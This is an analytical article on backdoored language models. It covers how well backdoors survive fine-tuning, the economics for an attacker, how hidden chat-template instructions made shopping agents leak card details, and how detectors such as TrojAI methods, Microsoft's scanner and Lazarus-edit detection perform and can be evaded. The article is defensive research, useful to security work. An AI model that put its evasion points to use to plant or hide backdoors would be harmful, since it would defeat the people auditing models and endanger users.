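The ordinary backdoors had all worked 100% of the time on release. Fine-tuning caused nearly all of the drop in that rate, and reinforcement learning then changed it little. The weakest surviving backdoor still worked in 7% of tests, which might be enough for an attacker whose trigger will appear many times. But when the trigger appeared at the earliest possible point in a task, the ordinary backdoor in the 7-billion-weight model worked only 2% of the time.

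Customers can weaken a backdoor more if they try to. Huang and colleagues studied a defence for someone who suspects a backdoor but does not know its trigger. The defender installs a second, known backdoor and then trains the model to ignore it, hoping that the unknown one will disappear too. In 115 experiments on a model with 8 billion weights, installing the second backdoor erased about 56% of the originals. Training the model to ignore the second backdoor removed most of the rest, and the original backdoor's success rate fell below 5% in 35 of 40 runs. When a model had two to four hidden backdoors, the first step erased only about 36% of them.

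This is encouraging, but unlike Zhan and colleagues, Huang and colleagues did not optimise their backdoors for survival. They also found traces of the original trigger inside a model that had stopped responding to it. A developer who suspects nothing also has little reason to make the effort.

The effects of merging and compression are less certain. Merging combines the weights of two or more models, which could weaken a backdoor that only one of them contains. Compression makes a model smaller by storing each weight less precisely or by deleting parts of the network (pruning). Researchers have used pruning together with fine-tuning to remove backdoors from image classifiers since 2018. Whether routine compression would remove a backdoor from a language model probably depends on where in the network the backdoor is. An attacker who expects a particular kind of compression could also test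 in advance whether the backdoor survives it.

### The access that researchers assume

Laboratory success rates are a poor guide to real attacks if no real attacker has the access that the experiments assume. For *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* (2023), Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues asked 271 people who worked with AI in industry who could access their data and models. All six of the attacks they considered, including backdoors, were possible against some real systems. But research on poisoning and backdoors typically assumed that the attacker could alter an impractically large share of the training data. In one of their examples, an outsider can access only 1% of a company's data, which would be too little for most of the attacks in the literature.

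The respondents came through personal contacts, LinkedIn and online communities, so they are not a random sample of the industry. The researchers also left out people who only used products such as ChatGPT, so the results describe organisations that worked directly with models and data. Those organisations are a different target for attackers than a chatbot pretrained on the public web.

The newer evidence comes from experiments, and several of them directly counter the objection. In Souly and colleagues' work, the attacker controls far less than 1% of the data. In Hu and colleagues' work, the attacker can add text to the web but knows nothing about the model's design, its other data or its post-training. In Zhan and colleagues' work, the attacker never sees the customer's training data, but knows what the customer wants the model to do and which agent software it will run in.

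Part of the criticism still holds. Researchers now assume much less access to training data than they did in 2023, but they still tend to assume that the poisoned data or tampered model reaches its target. The 92.7% success rate depends on getting half a million documents into the training data of a fairly small model, and Zhan and colleagues assume the customer has already accepted the attacker's model.

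### Difficulty as an explanation, before 2024 and now

From 2018 to 2023, difficulty was a good explanation for the lack of attacks through public data. An attacker who read the research would have concluded that backdooring a large model required poisoning a fixed percentage of its enormous training set, and many companies trained their models on data that outsiders could hardly alter. But difficulty was a poor explanation for the lack of tampered checkpoints, because researchers had been making them since 2017 and anyone with moderate skill could have done the same.

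The argument that lasting backdoors are hard to plant is weaker in 2026 than it once was, but it is still plausible that most attempts to poison the web would fail unnoticed. The attacker cannot see what the filters removed or how the developer trains the model, and cannot easily correct a mistake once the training data is fixed. A failed attempt would leave some odd documents in a collection of billions. A few such attempts may well have happened already.

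Skill and money are no longer much of an obstacle to planting a backdoor in a checkpoint. The $30 backdoor and the hardened one are only weeks old, so the lack of attacks using them means little so far. But anyone who could modify an open-weight model could already plant a backdoor with a small fine-tune, and criminals were uploading malicious models while that method was available. Fine-tuning by customers would have weakened some backdoors, but many people run a downloaded model without retraining it, which leaves any backdoor intact. The Mir2k attacker had already done the hardest part, getting people to download the model, so difficulty does not explain why the attacker did not alter the weights.

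## What attackers gain, and the cheaper routes to the same end

The simplest explanation for the Mir2k attacker's choice is that a hidden program was more profitable than a backdoor would have been. A criminal who wants passwords can steal them in many ways. A backdoor is the best choice only if it is more profitable than all the others, which is harder to achieve than making one work in a laboratory.

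### The comparison an attacker makes

Let p be the chance that an attack succeeds, V what success is worth to the attacker, and C what the attack costs, including the attacker's time and the risk of arrest. An attacker who weighs these things will put a backdoor in the weights only if

p_b V_b − C_b > p_a V_a − C_a

where b is the backdoor and a is the best alternative. A backdoor can be profitable and still lose this comparison. Weak incentives and cheap alternatives may sound like separate explanations for the lack of attacks, but they are the two sides of one inequality, and neither explains much without the other.

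For most attackers p_b is small, because the target has to adopt the tampered model and keep using it, and the trigger then has to reach the model. An attacker who controls some of the model's input can supply the trigger, but any other attacker has to choose a trigger that users will type anyway, and so risks the backdoor being found during testing.

The output must also have consequences, as when an agent runs a command that steals a password. A false answer about history rarely earns anyone money. The attacker also has to wait, perhaps for months, while people find the model, install it and come across the trigger, which lowers V for anyone who needs the money soon.

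### A worked example

A criminal who wants passwords and access keys from software developers' computers could publish an altered coding model. If, hypothetically, 1,000 developers downloaded it and the keys from each computer sold for $100, the keys from all 1,000 computers would bring in $100,000.

Half of the developers keep using the model. A fifth of those run it as an agent that can execute commands, the trigger appears for half of that group, and the payload then works four times in five. This gives p_b = 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.04, so the criminal can expect to compromise 40 computers and make $4,000. If the backdoor costs $1,000 to build and test, the expected gain is $3,000.

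Hidden instructions in the chat template depend on the same four conditions and would bring in the same $4,000, but they cost $200 to write. Code that runs when the model loads doesn't need a trigger or an agent. Suppose it costs $300 and reaches 150 of the 1,000 computers before the platform removes it. The criminal could instead try to slip code into a popular software package. Each attempt costs $20,000 and works one time in twenty, but a successful one would reach 20,000 computers.

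| Route | p | V | C | Expected gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Backdoor in the weights | 0.04 | $100,000 | $1,000 | $3,000 |
| Hidden instructions in the chat template | 0.04 | $100,000 | $200 | $3,800 |
| Code in the model's files | 0.15 | $100,000 | $300 | $14,700 |
| Code in a popular software package | 0.05 | $2,000,000 | $20,000 | $80,000 |

If the cost of planting the backdoor fell to $30, its expected gain would rise to $3,970. That is slightly more than the expected gain from the template, but only about a quarter of the expected gain from the code in the model's files. Reducing the planting cost can add at most $1,000 to the backdoor's expected gain, because that was the original cost.

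Wider use of agents would matter more. If four-fifths of the remaining users ran the model as an agent, the backdoor would gain $15,000 and overtake the code in the model's files. But the template would gain $15,800, because it benefits from agents in the same way.

Inspection would separate the two. If the platform also caught nine in ten malicious templates and scripts before anyone downloaded them, the expected gain would fall to $1,400 for the template and $1,200 for the code in the model's files, both far below the backdoor's. The software package would still be worth more than five times as much as the backdoor, but only to a criminal who could risk $20,000 on a one-in-twenty chance.

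### What a backdoor offers that other routes do not

A backdoor in the weights lasts unless further training removes it. It is still there after the victim changes every password, reinstalls the operating system and replaces the chat template.

A neural backdoor also gives the attacker deniability. Language models make mistakes and write insecure code on their own, so a victim who notices the payload may blame the model's quality. A stolen password or hidden script can't be explained that way once someone finds it.

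The third advantage is that scanners looking for malicious code find none in the weights. At present this helps an attacker little, because malicious templates get past the same scanners. It would help a good deal if the scanners caught those templates.

### Hidden instructions in the chat template

Altering a model's template is the closest alternative to planting a neural backdoor. Besides measuring the loss of factual accuracy, Fogel and colleagues tested whether altered templates could make 18 models include a web address of the attacker's choosing. With the trigger present, the models included the address about 90% of the time when it was visible, 81% when it was hidden in the formatting and 67% when it was encoded. Without the trigger, they never included it. Three of the models gave similar results in four different programs for running them, so an attacker would not need to know which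 program the victim used.

The researchers then ran 3,868 tests on agents. On one set of tasks, two models followed the hidden instructions in 61% and 69% of triggered tests. A third, Qwen3-8B, followed them in only 19%, often because it kept working on the user's task or ran out of room to reason. In a separate demonstration, an online shopping agent sent the buyer's card details to the attacker in all four triggered trials, then completed the purchase as usual.

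Fogel and colleagues also compare template backdoors with poisoning during training on eight properties that an attacker would want. Both survive a restart of the model, pass the platform's scans and escape defences that filter the user's input. The template is better on the three properties where they differ, because it needs no access to training, leaves the weights unchanged and costs little, so by this comparison an attacker loses nothing by choosing it.

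The comparison makes backdoors in the weights look a little less attractive to attackers than they are. Someone who tampers with a published checkpoint doesn't need access to the original developer's training, and the cost of tampering has fallen sharply. People can also read templates. The altered ones contained fewer than ten extra lines, which a customer would see by comparing one with the official version.

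The template's advantage lasts only while customers and platforms don't inspect templates. Fogel and colleagues uploaded poisoned models to Hugging Face, whose scanners raised no warning. They reported the problem to Hugging Face and LM Studio, which makes a program for running models, but neither company had committed to a fix when they wrote the paper. Fogel and colleagues counted about 180,000 repositories in April 2026 that used the most common format for such models, but only 3,130 distinct templates among them, few enough for a small team to read.

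Automatic checks would be less reliable, because companies often customise templates for legitimate reasons and an attacker can disguise the added lines. Attackers could therefore keep using templates for some time after platforms began scanning them.

### Prompt injection, stolen passwords and tampered software

With prompt injection, an attacker doesn't have to get the victim to adopt a particular model, which is the most awkward condition on the list. The injected instructions don't persist, and defences that inspect incoming text may stop them, but an attacker who needs to steal a key only once gains very little from persistence.

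Reports on real attacks show criminals targeting the software around models. The May edition of Google's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) reports that attackers had not found a way past the core security of the most advanced models and were using "traditional supply chain tactics" instead. Google sells such a model, so it has an interest in calling them resilient. Its account of what the attackers did is more useful because it draws on investigations at breached companies.

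The main example is TeamPCP, a criminal group. In late March 2026 it claimed responsibility for compromising several popular software projects, including Trivy, which scans software for security flaws, and LiteLLM, which connects other programs to language models. The group added a program that stole cloud keys and other credentials from the systems where companies build their software. It then made money from the stolen credentials through partnerships with ransomware and extortion gangs.

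LiteLLM handles the traffic between companies and their models, so TeamPCP was well placed to interfere with AI systems. Google warns that attackers could use this kind of access for new attacks on AI, but TeamPCP took keys, for which it already had business partners. Google's report also describes malicious add-ons for OpenClaw, a popular agent, that hid code for running unauthorised commands. Those attackers used an ordinary program to exploit agents' access to valuable things.

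An appendix sorts the attackers' methods by ATLAS catalogue entry. The list includes tampering with AI software but not poisoning training data or altering a model. Because it covers only attacks that somebody noticed, it is stronger evidence that the easier methods work than that nobody has tried backdooring a model.

Attackers also use AI to make older methods of attack easier. In March, Microsoft reported that attackers mostly used AI to produce text, code or media, such as phishing messages, and that it had not yet seen them use agents on a large scale. In September, CyberInsider reported that a criminal had used a group of AI agents to build and launch a large credential-theft operation in less than six hours. *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits* (Markovic, 2026) reported that, by November, Google's investigators had found an AI system that attacked known software flaws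 with no human input.

Six hours is hard for a backdoor to match. Demand for what such operations steal is also growing. The National CIO Review's *AI Agents Are Taking Over More of the Cyberattack Workflow* cites Google's finding that underground prices for stolen AI accounts and developer credentials more than doubled in 2026. Higher prices raise V for every route to those credentials, and the fastest route benefits most if attackers think prices may fall again.

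### The older argument that attackers keep things simple

Security researchers made a version of this argument before coding agents became common. Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022), in *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, wrote that attackers "use simple tactics" against systems that rely on machine learning. A gradient measures how small changes to an input would alter a model's output, and researchers use gradients to design inputs that fool a model. They urged researchers to consider what an attack would cost before treating it as a threat.

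Apruzzese and colleagues' argument is still current in some fields. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) cites it for the point that there is no concrete evidence of a real attacker using gradients to evade a network intrusion detector. The argument supports the idea that attackers avoid unnecessary mathematics, but it applies to backdoors only by analogy, because fooling a finished model is a different attack from planting a backdoor in one.

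In *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks*, Raff, Benaroch and Farris (2023) defined a company's risk as the probability of an attack multiplied by the loss it would cause. For poisoning, including poisoning that installs a backdoor, they put the loss as large and the probability at about zero. They called such attacks "unrealistic" or, where the attacker would need full knowledge of the victim's system, "impractical". They also looked for poisoning by an attacker without full knowledge of the system among eight supposedly real-world attacks on machine learning, drawn mainly from ATLAS, and found none.

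An attacker with enough access to manipulate a model may already have an easier way to achieve the same end. Someone who could secretly alter a hospital's medical images to change a diagnosis could probably alter the patient's record instead, with far less effort. The same reasoning applies to many backdoors. An intruder who can change the weights of a company's model may already be able to read the company's files.

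The researchers acknowledge, however, that the near-zero probability is their own judgement, so it can't count as separate evidence that attacks are rare. Their formula also uses the victim's loss, which can be very different from the attacker's gain. A backdoor that made a hospital's model misread scans could cost the hospital a lot of money but earn the attacker nothing, unless they found a way to demand payment.

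Raff and colleagues argued that an attacker who had to modify a lot of data would do better to spend the effort elsewhere. That argument is now weaker, because later experiments found that a few hundred documents can be enough for a simple backdoor. In the version they published in 2025, they add that their ratings describe the average company and do not rule out an attack by a particular actor with a particular purpose.

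### Criminals, states and insiders

The argument applies best to criminals. Most of them want money soon and don't much care whose, so if one victim is difficult they can move on to another. Secrecy has limited value to them, because a thief needs it only until the stolen keys have been sold, and an extortionist has to tell the victim about the attack to get paid.

In a recent extortion case reported by SiliconANGLE, attackers took drug research and a proprietary model from a healthcare organisation and threatened to publish both unless it paid. They may have been able only to copy the model, not change it. But even if they could have changed it, threatening to publish was simpler, because tampering would have required them to wait for the organisation to use the altered version and then find a way to profit from its mistakes.

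States are a harder case. An intelligence agency may want access to one particular laboratory and no other. It may be willing to wait years, and an operation may lose all its value if the target discovers it. For such an attacker, V depends on how long the access stays secret, so a backdoor's persistence and deniability matter much more than in the worked example. A model may also be one of the few things that engineers copy into a network with no internet connection. A backdoor could not easily send secrets out of such a network, but it could still put flaws into code written there.

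Some states already have the patience and familiarity with models that a backdoor attack would need. SiliconANGLE describes a group with alleged links to China that has targeted academic, medical and military research institutions over several years. Google suspects the group of running open-weight models inside other organisations' cloud systems, where commercial AI companies can't monitor its prompts. But the reported activity involves using models for the group's own work, not planting a backdoored model on a victim.

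States also have other covert methods, so a backdoor has to offer them more than those do. North Korean workers obtain remote technical jobs at foreign companies under false identities. Microsoft describes how they use AI to write applications, disguise their accents in interviews and keep up with the work once hired, and says it has disrupted thousands of accounts connected with such schemes. Such a worker gets a salary and legitimate access, and can look at the company's files without waiting for a trigger. Because these operations seem to be mainly about revenue, they also show that state-backed attackers do not always value secrecy over income.

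An insider at an AI developer doesn't have to persuade customers to adopt a backdoored model, which is the hardest condition for outsiders to meet, because customers already use the developer's models. The insider may also know which inputs the model will receive. But an employee who is caught could lose their job and possibly go to prison, so the risk of exposure is the largest part of C. This makes the deniability of a backdoor attractive, particularly to someone who expects to have left before the payload appears.

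An insider who wants money can copy the weights or sell a password, and one with a grudge can delete data. A backdoor makes the most sense for an insider who wants to influence what the model does for other people long after planting it. There are probably few such insiders, though one could do a great deal of harm. A state could also place a worker on a team that prepares training data, though no such case is public.

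Easier alternatives are a good explanation for the lack of criminal cases but only a partial one for the lack of cases involving spies or insiders. Criminals who offer malicious models to anyone who will download them are also easier to discover, so the public is more likely to hear about them than about an attacker who selects one target and values secrecy.

### What cheaper backdoors and more capable agents would change

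The main reply is that backdoors have become easier to plant, which lowers C_b, and that agents have raised V_b. When a model could only produce text, a payload worked only if a person believed or copied it. An agent with access to files, passwords and a command line can carry out the payload itself, and Fogel and colleagues note that it does so with whatever permissions the developer has given it.

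AI has made backdoors easier to plant, but it has also made software flaws easier to find. In May, Google reported that criminals had probably used an AI model to find and exploit a previously unknown flaw that let them bypass two-factor authentication, and had planned to use it against many victims at once. An agent's permissions are also just as useful to an attacker who has tampered with its template or add-ons as to one who has backdoored its weights. Less effort and greater rewards therefore make attacks on AI systems in general more likely, without necessarily favouring attacks on the weights.

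The two views predict different behaviour. If criminals leave the weights alone because easier methods exist, they should keep using scripts and templates for as long as these work, however easy it becomes to plant backdoors. They should switch only after platforms begin to inspect templates and block code in model files, and even then many would probably try disguised templates first. If easier planting and agents matter more, some criminals should start tampering with weights while templates are still easy to abuse. They would probably target coding models first and rely on published tools.

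The limited evidence supports the first view. Fogel and colleagues released their work on templates in February 2026, and by November criminals were hiding instructions in templates on Hugging Face. There is no sign that the criminals had read the paper, but they were evidently willing to tamper with models once the method was easy enough. The timdedid models were aimed at agents, so their maker had seen the greater potential gain and still did not alter the weights. Two campaigns are a small sample, though, and the backdoor methods that need the fewest resources are still very new.

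State attackers would have less reason to wait for platforms to tighten their checks. If the weights became an attractive target, these attackers would break in and look for permission to alter training data or stored checkpoints, whereas earlier intruders mostly copied files. They would also try to make everything look untouched.

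## Whether current detection would find a backdoor

An intruder can delete logs and restore file dates, but a neural backdoor has to change the weights. Customers who download the model receive the changed weights, so any of them could in principle find the backdoor. The lack of confirmed cases is much more reassuring if detection tools work well and people regularly run them on the models in use.

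### Testing what the model does

The simplest way to examine a model is to give it inputs and check its outputs. A customer can do this even when the developer keeps the weights private. But a tester will see the backdoor's payload only if an input contains the trigger. Suppose the trigger is a sequence of three words from a vocabulary of 50,000. There are 125 trillion such sequences, and a tester who tried a million every second would need about four years to try them all.

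Standard benchmarks don't help much in finding a backdoor, because they measure ordinary work, which a good backdoor barely affects. Zeng and colleagues gave 88 computer tasks to Qwen3.6-27B, an open-weight model, and to two versions they had edited with Lazarus. The original completed 41 tasks and each edited version completed 37. A customer without the original would have no baseline to compare the edited model's score with. Each model also had only one attempt per task, so the gap could easily be due to chance.

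### Comparing a model with a clean copy

An examiner who has an unmodified copy of the model can first check whether the two files are identical. If they aren't, the examiner can subtract one set of weights from the other to see where they differ. Zeng and colleagues recommend this comparison to model-sharing platforms because fine-tuning and compression change many weights slightly, whereas Lazarus changes a few by a lot.

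The comparison works best on a model presented as an exact copy of an official release, because any difference is then suspicious. Developers can make the comparison easier by signing their files cryptographically. A signature lets a customer check who released a file and whether anyone has changed it since, but not whether the file was safe when the developer signed it.

If an attacker poisons the data for a model's original training, as Hu and colleagues did in their experiments, or an insider tampers with the model before release, every official copy contains the backdoor and no clean version exists for comparison. Comparison is also hard to interpret when the publisher has openly changed the weights. Anyone comparing an "uncensored" model with its original would expect differences, and a backdoor that the publisher planted by fine-tuning could be spread among them.

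### Looking for oddities in the weights

Weight analysis looks for statistical traces of a backdoor without running the model. The examiner usually needs other models of roughly the same kind as the suspect, some clean and some backdoored. A program reduces each model to a list of measurements, such as the average, maximum and spread of the weights in each layer. The examiner then trains a classifier to distinguish clean models from backdoored ones using these measurements, and uses it to estimate the probability that the suspect model contains a backdoor.

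A team in TrojAI, the US intelligence research programme, explained why an image classifier might contain traces of a backdoor. If a trigger works on every image, the final layer has to assign almost any image containing it to the attacker's chosen class. The weights leading to that class therefore tend to add up to an unusually large total, which a standard outlier test can detect.

Reese and colleagues report detection results as an AUC (area under the curve), the chance that a detector gives a randomly chosen backdoored model a higher score than a randomly chosen clean one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect detector gives 1.0. TrojAI tested detectors in rounds, each with a new set of models. Across seven of these rounds, one weight-analysis method scored at least 0.95 in five. It scored only 0.75 on models that find objects in photographs and 0.72 on models that identify malicious network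 traffic. A second method scored 0.52 on the same object-finding models, barely better than guessing.

The first method's main advantage is speed. In six of those seven rounds, it examined every model in under 50 minutes in total. The object-finding round took about 34 hours because the method extracted many more measurements.

Accuracy fell as models got larger, even with the same dataset and trigger type. Reese and colleagues suggest that an attacker has to change individual weights noticeably in a small model but can spread many slight changes across a large one. They advise caution about the trend, partly because different designs are hard to compare. A larger model also yields more measurements, so the classifier needs more example models to learn from, and large models are expensive to produce. They nevertheless conclude in their summary that the method becomes much less effective on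 large, complex models, which matter most for this question.

A clean reference model also helped the second team on some models. Subtracting its weights before taking measurements raised the AUC from 0.90 to 0.96 on one set of object-detection models and from 0.90 to 0.97 on question-answering models, but made no useful difference on the set where the method had scored 0.52.

Attackers can also try to disrupt the measurements by reordering a network's neurons, which changes where corresponding weights appear but not what the network does. The same mismatch arises without an attack when developers start training from different random weights. Sorting the weights by size before analysis raised the AUC from 0.54 to 0.87 on small networks that read handwritten digits. However, sorting discards information about position, and the AUC fell from 1.00 to 0.80 on one set of models that had started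 from the same pretrained weights.

### Working backwards to the trigger

Trigger inversion runs the model and tries to reconstruct an input that would activate a backdoor. For an image classifier, the examiner picks a possible target class and starts with some clean images and a blank pattern. A program adds the pattern to the images, measures how far the model is from choosing the target class, and adjusts the pattern to bring it closer, using the kind of calculation that adjusts weights during training. After many repetitions, the pattern pushes images into that class. The examiner then repeats the process for the other classes. If one class needs a much smaller pattern than the rest, that pattern may be a trigger.

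Searching for a trigger gives the examiner a candidate that other people can test on the model. This is much better evidence than a probability from weight analysis, although ordinary training can also produce trigger-like weaknesses. The search takes a lot of computing. It also relies on the trigger being small and always the same, and it can work poorly when several triggers lead to the same output.

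The table compares the two approaches in seven TrojAI rounds. It shows the better score of the two weight analysis methods described above and the best team's score for trigger inversion.

| Models examined | Weight analysis (AUC) | Trigger inversion (AUC) |
|---|---|---|
| Object detectors, 2022 | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| Image classifiers, September 2022 | 0.99 | 0.86 |
| Object detectors, February 2023 | 0.75 | 0.93 |
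| Game-playing agents, July 2023 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Game-playing agents, August 2023 | 0.95 | 1.00 |
| Detectors of malicious Android apps, November 2023 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Detectors of malicious network traffic, February 2024 | 0.72 | 0.71 |

Reese and colleagues call trigger inversion arguably the programme's most successful approach, especially as models grew. But it did not win every round, and its results depended heavily on the team using it. On the image classifiers of February 2021, three teams that used it scored 0.93, 0.90 and 0.61.

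In the April 2024 language-model round, two teams achieved a perfect AUC of 1.00. One of them used BAIT, which reconstructs the text an attacker wants the model to produce instead of reconstructing the trigger. Yet the same report calls large language models a "security crisis" and says they make traditional detection methods obsolete.

The perfect scores are compatible with the warning because they apply to models the organisers built for that round, while the warning is mostly about attacks that are harder to search for. A trigger might be an abstract idea or the direction a conversation has taken, and the number of possible text inputs is enormous. BAIT's approach is also best suited to payloads that are one particular piece of text. If the payload is a subtle flaw in whatever code the user requests, there is no single text to reconstruct.

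### Detectors outside the tests they were built for

In practice, an examiner does not know which kind of backdoor to expect, so a detector needs to work on models unlike those its makers developed it on. TrojAI's evaluators tested this by running detectors from each of three image-classification rounds (August 2020, December 2020 and February 2021) on models from the other two. They chose rounds with the same task because most detectors were too specialised to run on a different task.

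Many detectors did poorly even when the task was the same. A team that included Purdue and Rutgers universities built detectors that did well on the December 2020 models. Some of these also worked on the August 2020 models, but none worked well on those from February 2021. The team's later detectors did well on the February 2021 and August 2020 models and reasonably well on those from December. Detectors from the research institute SRI did well on the February 2021 models but failed on the models from both earlier rounds.

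These results suggest that detectors can improve as their makers see more kinds of backdoor, so a detector is likely to be weakest against the first attacker to use a new kind. Nobody has a collection of real criminal backdoors that could be used to improve detectors.

Published results probably overstate how well defences would work, because many researchers test them under easy conditions. *SoK*, the review of 183 defence papers, reports that more than 73% of defences were tested on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, or CIFAR-10, a set of tiny photographs in ten categories. Only about 20% of the papers used ImageNet-1K, which has more than a million larger photographs in 1,000 categories. The attacks were often old too, and none of the five most commonly tested dated from after 2021.

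Only nine of the 183 papers in the review reported how stealthy the attacks were. About 58% considered an adaptive attacker, who knows about the defence and tries to get around it. This contradicts the claim in the review's introduction that such tests almost never happen. Still, 42% is a large share of papers to leave out the attacker who matters most, since anyone planning a serious backdoor attack can read the defence papers.

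The reviewers then ran around 3,000 experiments of their own, using 16 defences. On ImageNet-1K, only Metasift blocked the backdoors while preserving the model's ordinary accuracy. Metasift works on the training data before training begins, so it can't help a customer who has downloaded a finished model. Most of the defences try to remove backdoors or filter out poisoned data, not just detect backdoors, so the experiments don't measure how often detectors fail. They do show that a defence's success on small images doesn't reliably predict its success on larger ones.

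### Microsoft's scanner for language models

Microsoft announced a scanner in February 2026 that avoids some of the problems with the TrojAI methods. It needs the model's weights, but not a collection of example models, a clean reference model or prior knowledge of the trigger or payload.

The scanner relies on language models' tendency to memorise parts of their training data. It first gives the model the special markers that normally surround a chat message, but no message. A backdoored model may respond with fragments of the examples the attacker used to plant the backdoor, sometimes including the trigger. The scanner extracts short pieces of text from these responses and tests them as possible triggers.

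The scanner checks how a piece of text in a prompt changes the model's behaviour. A language model's attention mechanism determines how much each part of the input influences the next word. When Microsoft's researchers gave backdoored models a trigger, this mechanism processed the trigger almost separately from the rest of the prompt. The trigger also made the output much less random. A request for a poem can have many different answers, but a backdoor can make the model produce the same sentence every time. The scanner combines these signs into a score for each candidate trigger and ranks the candidates.

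The search does not always have to find the exact trigger, because incomplete or misspelled versions often activated the backdoors. In some models, a single token from the trigger was enough. This makes the search far easier than the brute-force guessing described earlier.

The researchers tested the scanner on models with between 270 million and 14 billion weights. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that the scanner detected 36 of 41 models with a fixed payload (87.8%) and flagged none of 13 clean models. On six models with a harder payload, writing insecure code, it reconstructed a working trigger for most but not all.

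The scanner wrongly flagged none of the 13 clean models, which is a good result but from a small sample. A scanner that wrongly flags one clean model in five would still have about a 5% chance of making no mistakes on 13. Showing that the false-positive rate is very low would require testing hundreds of clean models.

According to AI News' *Microsoft unveils method to detect sleeper agent backdoors*, Microsoft's scanner did better than BAIT, which had scored perfectly in TrojAI's language-model round. The two results don't conflict, because they came from different sets of backdoored models, but they are a good reason not to treat any one score as a measure of a detector's general ability.

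Microsoft lists several limits of the scanner. It cannot examine models available only through a developer's servers. It works best when the trigger always produces the same response, and it may miss triggers planted to identify a model's owner. The researchers had not tried it on models that also process images or sound. An attacker could also train a backdoor to ignore inexact versions of its trigger, which would remove one of the scanner's advantages.

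The memorisation step may be the weakest point. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested it on a backdoor that responded to an obsessive interest in Harry Potter instead of a fixed phrase. Only one of the 512 short texts that the model generated without a prompt was related to the backdoor. It was an ordinary question about a book title, which would not have activated the backdoor. When the researchers ranked the texts using their own method, which compares models, this question came second, but first and third place went to meaningless strings of numbers or arithmetic.

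This test covered one backdoor, and the researchers sampled text without running the rest of the scanner. But the result fits Microsoft's own description of fixed responses as the easier case. The scanner might also struggle with a backdoor planted by editing weights directly. Lazarus needs no poisoned training text, so there may be no poisoning examples to extract from the model.

A company can also monitor a model's internal activity while the model is in use. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* describes experiments in which simple classifiers detected that a sleeper agent was about to misbehave, with an AUC above 0.99. Some were trained on general examples that did not include the trigger. Such monitoring could help a company stop a payload as it happens, but it can't show a customer whether a model is safe to download, because there is nothing to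 detect until the trigger appears.

### Detecting Lazarus edits

Zeng and colleagues devised their edits with help from AI agents, then used AI agents to look for them. Lazarus edits rarely active neurons, each of which promotes one token of the payload. Such a neuron usually needs unusual weights to override the rest of the network at the right moment.

The researchers assembled 114 edited checkpoints and 103 public ones that they had not edited. They first asked two commercial models, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, to examine each checkpoint for up to two hours. The auditors could inspect the checkpoint's weights and run it, but received no clean reference model and no hint about the trigger, the payload or where the edit might be.

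| Auditor | Checkpoints | Judged edited | Judged clean | No decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 114 edited | 83 | 0 | 31 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 103 clean | 1 | 0 | 102 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 114 edited | 64 | 47 | 3 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 103 clean | 2 | 96 | 5 |

Astra found more of the edits but never declared a model clean, so it could not have reassured a customer. Opus did declare models clean, but 47 of those contained a backdoor. Both made very few false accusations. These results are impressive for general-purpose models that did not know what to look for and had no specialised detection program.

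The researchers then built a faster detector from the clues the language models had used. It measures the size of the incoming and outgoing weights of each neuron in the model's last feed-forward layer and looks for the neuron that differs most from the rest. Using these clues alone, the detector caught 32 of the 35 edited checkpoints in the final test but also flagged 10 of the 31 clean ones.

To reduce the false alarms, the researchers added three measurements based on their knowledge of how Lazarus works. One checks whether a neuron's output points towards a particular token, as it would if the neuron produced part of a payload. The combined detector still caught 32 of 35 edited checkpoints (91.4%) and flagged only 3 of 31 clean ones (9.7%). It did not need a clean reference model.

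These rates apply only to edits made in the same way. All 114 edited checkpoints were variants of three base models, and the researchers divided them at random between training and testing, so the detector was trained on models closely related to those it was tested on. It examines only the last feed-forward layer, where Lazarus makes its changes. It could therefore miss a backdoor in an earlier layer, or one that an attacker had spread over many weights by fine-tuning.

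The low false-positive rate also depended on information that a defender would not normally have. An attack's inventors know what traces it should leave, but someone checking an unfamiliar model for an unknown backdoor must start with more general clues, which wrongly flagged about a third of the clean checkpoints in this test. An attacker who has read the paper also knows which traces to avoid. The researchers proved that the edit is detectable under certain conditions, but the proof assumes one edited neuron for each token of the payload. Using several neurons per token would break that assumption, although nobody knows yet how well such an attack would work.

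Zeng and colleagues say they need to test the detector on other kinds of edit, and advise companies to treat an audit as evidence rather than a guarantee. Still, the result counts against the idea that backdoors in weights are undetectable. Defenders can build a useful detector for a known technique within months.

### What the undetectability theorems prove

Some researchers have asked whether a backdoor could be impossible to detect, however good the tools become. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a bank that pays a company to train a loan-approval model. The company keeps a secret key, which it can use to get any application approved by altering a few details, such as the last digits of the requested amount. The bank wants to know whether the model has a backdoor.

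Let h be an honestly trained model and h′ a backdoored one. A test D examines a model and outputs 1 if it suspects a backdoor. The backdoor is undetectable if, for every efficient test D, the difference

|Pr[D(h′) = 1] − Pr[D(h) = 1]|

is negligible, which means that it shrinks extremely fast as the secret key gets longer. "Efficient" excludes tests that would take an impractically long time to run.

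Goldwasser and colleagues prove, for two situations, that a company training a classifier for a bank can plant a backdoor the bank cannot detect. In the first, the bank can only send inputs to the model and see its answers. The company can then plant a backdoor in any classifier, and the bank could not find even one input on which the honest and backdoored versions differ. The proof assumes that secure digital signatures exist, which few cryptographers doubt.

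The other result applies when the bank can see all of the weights and the training data. That access makes the attacker's task much harder, and the proof covers only two simple kinds of model, one of them a network with a single hidden layer. The company follows the normal training procedure on the normal data and tampers only with the random numbers the procedure uses. The proof assumes that certain mathematical problems, such as finding a hidden cluster in a random network of connections, cannot be solved efficiently.

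*Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) extends the second situation to networks with many layers. The backdoor remains hidden even from an examiner who has every weight and unlimited computing power. The examiner's advantage over guessing is at most about √(m/n), where n is the number of input values and m is the smaller number to which the first layer reduces them. For a layer that reduces 10,000 values to 100, this is 0.1, ignoring some slowly growing factors, so an examiner could still do slightly better than chance.

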